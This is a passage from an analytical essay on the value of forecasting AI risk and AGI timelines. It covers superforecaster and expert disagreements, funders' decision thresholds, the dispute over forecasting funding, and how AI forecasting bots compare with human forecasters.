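He doubted that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Forecasters improve by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, and they can't do that often with questions that take decades to resolve. They may also learn habits that serve them badly over longer periods, such as assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think", which is good advice about the next six months but could be bad advice about the next thirty years.

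Forecasters can build a good record by ignoring rare disasters. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. In about 82% of decades it doesn't happen (0.98 to the tenth power), and anyone who said 0% every year ends the decade with a better score than someone who correctly said 2%. Selecting forecasters by their records over a few quiet years could therefore favour people who underestimate such risks. Samotsvety's high estimates suggest that its members were not selected this way, or that other kinds of selection outweighed the effect, but the problem is serious for any team with a short record.

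Vague terms are another difficulty. Yagudin knew of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI", and "existential risk" can mean human extinction or the loss of most of humanity's potential. Defining such terms precisely takes a lot of work, but without it forecasters answer slightly different questions. Samotsvety's own AGI forecasts used different definitions in 2022 and 2023, so the change between them is hard to interpret.

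Finally, many of the most important questions resolve too late. If AI permanently disempowers humanity, nobody will be around to score the forecasts. Prizes don't help much, because a forecaster has little reason to predict a future in which the prize would be worthless. A high forecast can also lead people to reduce the risk, and when the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster looks wrong. Asking what would happen if nobody acted avoids this problem, but nobody can resolve that question once people do act.

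Sempere thought forecasting AI worked about as well as the alternatives, such as think-tank reports, online debate or deferring to prominent intellectuals, none of which he thought were great. He did not conclude that people should give up on forecasting AI. His comparison is a reasonable defence of making the forecasts, but it gives much less support to any particular number. He also noted that another group of good short-range forecasters had been far less impressed by AI.

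### Superforecasters who disagree

That group took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on various risks. They worked in teams, wrote rationales and tried to persuade one another.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the superforecaster median was 2.13% and the expert median was 12%.

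Samotsvety's 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' extinction figure, but it is an estimate of AI takeover, which needn't kill everyone. Some participants argued that an AI would struggle to reach people in remote places and would have little reason to try. That is an argument against extinction, but it has little bearing on the chance of losing control, so Samotsvety's number should be higher for that reason alone. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the superforecasters also thought a much smaller catastrophe was unlikely.

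A survey after the tournament allows a closer comparison, because it used almost the same definition of AGI as the FTX Foundation. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. Samotsvety's figure on the same assumption was 38%, or 23% for the five members from outside effective altruism. Extinction is still a narrower outcome than the one Samotsvety estimated, and Samotsvety's question had no end date. But extending the deadline to 2200 raised the superforecasters' figure only to 3%. The two groups also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but the gap remains when both assume it arrives by 2070, so they must disagree mainly about what happens afterwards.

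The superforecasters' AGI forecasts also illustrate Sempere's complaint about vague terms. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Hadshar reports that in the later survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under the definition based on replacing human labour.

Both groups have excellent short-range records, so we can't use those records to decide which to believe. The tournament's organizers instead tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters did it better than experts. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which might only mean that they were a small group who had talked to each other a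 lot. Nobody yet knows whether this skill correlates with accuracy over decades.

The first test of these forecasts will come in 2030, though it won't show who is right about the danger. Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by then, and the tournament's superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm it had arrived. If AGI clearly arrives in time to satisfy both definitions, Samotsvety will have given that outcome about 31 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only about 1.4 times the probability that Samotsvety did (0.99/0.69), so Samotsvety will lose little credibility.

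The superforecasters seem to have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Some superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. But correcting their timelines would still leave the superforecasters far from Samotsvety, since even assuming AGI by 2070 raised their risk estimate only to 1%.

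Experts also haven't moved towards Samotsvety's view as AI has improved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts now give such a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's AI experts had said 0.35% and 5%. The two panels were different, so the lower 2050 figure may not mean that anyone has become less worried.

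The tournament's participants disagreed less about which risks to prioritize than about how likely those risks were. In surveys before and after the tournament, they divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among several global risks, and both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. They also divided $50 billion, assuming that nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when dividing the $50 billion, and only in the second survey. They may have thought the risk from AI was small but underfunded.

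## When forecasts help funders and policymakers, and when they do not

Whether an accurate forecast helps a funder depends on what she would have done without it. For example, a hypothetical funder can afford only one of two grants. Grant A is worth 10 if AGI, by her chosen definition, arrives by 2035, and 2 if it doesn't. Grant B is worth 5 either way. If the probability of AGI by 2035 is p, grant A is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p on average, which is more than grant B only when p is above 37.5%.

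She starts at 31%, so she prefers grant B. A forecast that moves her to 25% doesn't change her choice, however much work went into it. If a forecast moves her to 45% instead, the average value of grant A rises to 5.6, so she switches to A and gains 0.6 on average.

If the forecast can only be 25% or 45%, then before she commissions it she should expect 45% three times in ten, because only that mixture averages to her current 31%. The forecast is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to her. A forecast from someone who knew the answer for certain would be worth 1.55, since she could choose grant A whenever AGI was coming in time and grant B otherwise.

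Research into what each grant would achieve could change her decision as easily as a better forecast of when AGI will arrive. If grant A were worth 14 rather than 10 when AGI arrives by 2035, the threshold for choosing it would fall to 25%, and she should choose it at 31% without any new forecast.

### The Future Fund's thresholds

Funders seldom publish thresholds like this, but the FTX Foundation's Future Fund came close in September 2022. Beckstead, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, gave his own probabilities for three propositions, along with the values that would significantly alter the fund's thinking about AI:

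| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund used the same definition of AGI as the foundation's questions to Samotsvety, based on cheap AI replacing all human labour. It offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a threshold, and up to $1.5 million for larger changes. Beckstead said large changes would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. He also said better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, but he didn't tie any grant to a threshold.

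Samotsvety's answers to the foundation that month fell on both sides of the 35% threshold. The whole team gave existential catastrophe a 38% chance, while the five members outside effective altruism gave it 23%. The comparison is rough because the team's question wasn't limited to loss of control. Still, a funder with these thresholds would have had to decide which members to trust.

One reader objected that the prizes covered only some of the beliefs that determine where money should go. A tenfold change in the estimated cost of solving AI alignment would alter the value of AI grants as much as a tenfold change in the risk, and would probably be easier to argue for, but it would not win a prize. The objection is good, and changing 10 to 14 in the invented example illustrates the same point.

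FTX went bankrupt within weeks, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. So nobody learned whether crossing a threshold would have changed any funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran its own contest with looser criteria. An essay could win without changing any panelist's probability if it clarified a concept or identified a crux, meaning a disagreement that would change someone's view or action if settled.

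### Questions that someone would act on

Lifland suggested that forecasting questions are more likely to matter if they target a crux with a clear path to action and resolve soon, so that people find out whose picture of AI is more accurate. Generalists should be able to get up to speed on them fairly quickly. The questions should also need judgment more than extrapolation, since a simple formula can extend a trend when there is plenty of data.

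His method is to take two people who disagree, say one who expects transformative AI around 2030 and one who expects it after 2100, and write questions about the earliest events on which their predictions differ. Lifland hoped that the answers would show which of the two had the better model of the world, and that the crowd's forecast would give an early hint.

People have found it very hard to come up with forecasting questions that would settle disagreements about AI risk. Sempere notes that a series of debates in late 2021 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about AI takeover, did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. He suspects that some views about AI make few distinctive predictions until it is too late. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought worried and sceptical forecasters together and estimated how much closer the answer to each candidate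 question would bring the two sides. By the end, the sceptics had raised their estimate of existential risk from AI only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Sempere complains that questions about AI are rarely tied to a decision. He contrasts them with the questions someone might ask before starting a company: how often startups succeed, how often her friends' startups have succeeded, and how her own past projects have gone. She can turn the answers into a distribution of returns and compare it with keeping her job. The first questions in the Forecasting AI Progress tournament, by contrast, included how many papers on language processing would appear between 2021 and 2030, what share of US output would come from software and information services in late 2030, and how much performance per dollar the best graphics chip would offer.

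He would rather ask whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, whether a funder will renew its support for an organization, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own AI safety grants. He admits these might be worse forecasting questions. Judges could easily disagree about whether an agenda had succeeded. The other two are easier to settle because the funder supplies the answer, but forecasters would score well by predicting the funder's opinion, even when the funder is wrong.

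Even so, Sempere rated forecasting "OK" compared with the alternatives. He thought a brilliant theorist might do better, and suggested Eric Drexler "on a good day", but a funder would need to know in advance which theorist to pick. He also warned against replacing forecasts with scenario planning, which might assume even more about how events will unfold and offer no way to notice that every scenario is wrong.

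### Numbers and reasons

Even when a forecast crosses a threshold, the funder has to believe it. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch who used to work at Metaculus, argued in 2024 that bare probabilities rarely persuade anyone. He had often seen senior people glance at a calibration chart, nod, and ask how to use the forecast, even when he had chosen the questions to suit them.

Schwarz divides a forecast's rationale into facts, reasons and models, and he thinks AGI forecasters use models far too little. One such model, in Carlsmith's report, breaks the risk from AI into six steps and gives each a probability. A reader who thinks one of the probabilities is too high can replace it and see how the overall risk changes, which she can't do with a crowd's median.

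Forecasters rarely have time to build such models. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. Lifland told Schwarz that AI safety most needed "deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses". Schwarz would rather have good facts, reasons and models on a few questions than fairly accurate probabilities for all 700 or so on Arb's list. His company sells forecasts of this kind, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but Samotsvety's unexplained range of 3% to 91.5% for AI takeover illustrates the problem with giving probabilities without reasons.

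A colleague of his added that reasons make it easier to combine forecasts. Readers can't tell from the probabilities alone whether two forecasters used the same evidence, and this changes the combined forecast. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. If they relied on entirely separate evidence, their combined odds are (7/3)² = 49/9, or about 84%, but if both relied on the same report, the combined forecast is still 70%.

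Some readers defended bare numbers, which can show what people believe, where they disagree and when opinion shifts. From Samotsvety's range, for example, a funder can at least see that the team's 25% isn't settled. Schwarz accepted that detecting shifts was probably the best argument for bare numbers. A shift is a reason to look for an explanation, but someone who saw only the dates could not tell why the Community Prediction for general AI moved to a later date during 2025 and then back again.

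### Lifland's move to models and scenarios

Lifland's later work follows this argument. In the comments on Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he explained that he is now much more excited about work like AI 2027 than about "Tetlockian" forecasting. In that kind of forecasting, named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, many people each spend a little time on a precise question. He thinks a scenario's main value comes from deep thinking and new frameworks, not from the particular numbers.

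He hasn't given up on the older kind. He expects important questions to become easier to define and trends to become more informative as AGI gets closer. He also helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmarks, company revenue and other indicators a year ahead. The survey is meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts it well, not to produce forecasts that are directly useful for decisions.

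Lifland is cautious even about that. Forecasters who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well in the 2025 survey as those who expected it later, and he thinks some people have read too much into how high two well-known AI researchers ranked on so few questions. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and called the decision to run it borderline.

The AI 2027 scenario probably reached more people. One commenter believed that the US vice president had read it, and Lifland said people had told his team that they took the scenario more seriously as events came to resemble it. Neither is evidence that it changed a policymaker's decisions. Abramovitch worries that AI safety advocates will seem to have raised a false alarm, and lose credibility, if the scenario's dates pass without the predicted events. Lifland shares some of that worry but doubts that a delay of a few years would discredit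 them with everyone. He and Kokotajlo have publicly graded the scenario's predictions, which partly answers Sempere's objection that scenarios provide no way to notice mistakes.

In January 2026, Lifland forecast a superhuman coder in early 2032. His group, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In November it published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

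A change that large would cross most funders' thresholds, if they believed it. The main evidence given for it is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. A sceptical funder can therefore examine that estimate and, if she finds it too high, decide how much of the change to accept.

### The dispute over funding

Abramovitch argued against forecasting even though he had been the top forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made money on a real-money prediction market. He estimated that effective altruist donors had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, but he could find no case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. By comparison, donors to other causes can point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity.

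His total is rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy he had listed, denied receiving millions. *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026), a reply by a Manifold user, puts the contribution of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, at about $50 million over nearly a decade. Even $50 million would be a lot to spend without visible results.

Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were useful, donors would pay for forecasters and for markets on important questions, not mainly for platforms and tools. The Manifold user compared paying forecasters to paying encyclopedia writers instead of funding Wikipedia. A platform can keep producing forecasts long after the grant that built it runs out. Abramovitch replied that Manifold had cost about $6,000 for each daily user, more than the roughly $5,000 he says it takes to save a child's life. They disagree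 more about past funding than future funding, since the Manifold user also doubts that tens of millions of dollars more would bring a great return.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had already closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Forecasting projects about AI will now presumably compete directly with AI safety projects for funding, which is a fairer test of their value than having a separate budget. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024) made that comparison when the programme began, and judged most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants much less valuable than its AI safety grants. The commenter also called Metaculus and INFER "underwhelming" for their visible impact per dollar.

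Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the fullest reply. He said the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up dangerous capabilities, senior US national security officials, and research at government agencies, but that he could not publish most of the details. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Until someone independent sees the evidence, outsiders can conclude little from these cases, because people can consult a forecast without it affecting their decision.

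Rosenberg's best public example of forecasts helping a funder concerns AI benchmarks. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their answers showed that progress on those benchmarks was not a crux in the dispute about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy told the institute that this had played a part in its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Open Philanthropy was judging work by a group it supported, having recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022. Even so, this is a clear case of forecasts contributing to a funding decision, and they did so by identifying questions that did not divide people rather than by estimating the probability of catastrophe.

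Forecasts can also influence decisions for the worse. One critic suggested that the institute might have made AI companies' policies worse, because superforecasters put the risk of extinction so low. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and with public resources such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. Abramovitch accepted that measurement is hard but said it is possible. The institute could estimate how much money a decision affected and how much its forecasts changed the odds of that decision. Without such estimates, the comparison explains why evidence is scarce but doesn't show that forecasting deserves the money more than a think tank does.

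Rosenberg also pointed out that AI timelines affect many people's career choices. 80,000 Hours, for example, bases some of its career advice on them. This is probably the largest effect anyone named in the dispute. But much of it comes from long reports and scenarios such as AI 2027, so it is better evidence for the usefulness of Lifland's current work than for that of a platform where people spend a few minutes on each question. The number of people who changed careers is also not evidence that they were right to do so.

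Another defence is that forecasting finds talented people. Joel Becker, also a former top Manifold trader, went on to study AI's effect on programmers' productivity at the research group METR, and Lifland and Wildeford are other examples. One reader noted that such people might have done well anyway, but a lawyer replied that he would never have worked with Epoch without his Metaculus record. Abramovitch guessed that at most 25 people owed their roles to forecasting, and more likely five to ten. By his figures, that is at least $4 million per person, which is far too much if finding them were the only benefit.

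Almost everyone who defended forecasting in detail worked in the field or forecast as a hobby, and Abramovitch told Rosenberg to assume that he was overrating its usefulness. Sempere has the opposite incentive problem. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026), he says he feels freer to speak because a grant related to his newsletter will not be renewed. He thinks prediction markets are hard to connect to real decisions, whereas buying a share in a company is itself a decision. He made a similar point before he mentioned losing the grant, in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), where he described a "Cassandra problem" in which being right doesn't matter if nobody has arranged to use the prediction.

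One commenter said he had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but did not change his mind. A few private decisions like this wouldn't justify $100 million, but they show how forecasts can be used. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a forecasting platform for social science, knew of no randomized trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions, and was working on one.

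### Whether AI forecasters reduce the need for human ones

Much of the money in dispute paid for human forecasters and the platforms they use, and bots may soon do a large part of that work. Metaculus has compared a team of its Pro Forecasters with a team of the best bots since 2024. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the Pros won the first four comparisons by 9 to 20 points per question, with their largest lead in the fourth, in spring 2025. A straight-line projection showed simple bots overtaking the Pros around June 2027. By the summer 2026 results that Wilson reported, the Pros' lead had almost disappeared. The winning bots are more elaborate than the simple ones in the projection, but they have caught up very quickly.

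These comparisons are more convincing than earlier claims that bots had matched the best humans, because Metaculus asks about events that have not happened yet. Most of the earlier claims relied on questions whose answers were already known, and a bot can pick up the answer from its training data or from a web page with the wrong date.

Even before the summer results came out, forecasters disagreed about how close AI was to matching top human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted parity in about six months and reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that AI had not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it acknowledged that the sample was small. It argued that bots follow markets and so overreact to the news when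 markets do. It also cited the Pros' large lead over bots on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared.

A funder therefore has much less need to recruit a crowd for questions that resolve within months. Rosenberg expects policy researchers to give bots confidential documents and ask for exactly the forecasts they need, including large numbers of conditional ones, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce a risk. He has found that conditional forecasts are often the most helpful to decision-makers, but human forecasters get bored of making them. The hypothetical funder could ask when AGI will come and what each grant would achieve if it came early or late. Abramovitch concludes that funders can relax and leave forecasting to the AIs, though they would still have to choose the questions.

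The bots' record, like Samotsvety's, is limited to short-term questions. Typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. No bot has made a ten-year forecast that can be scored yet.
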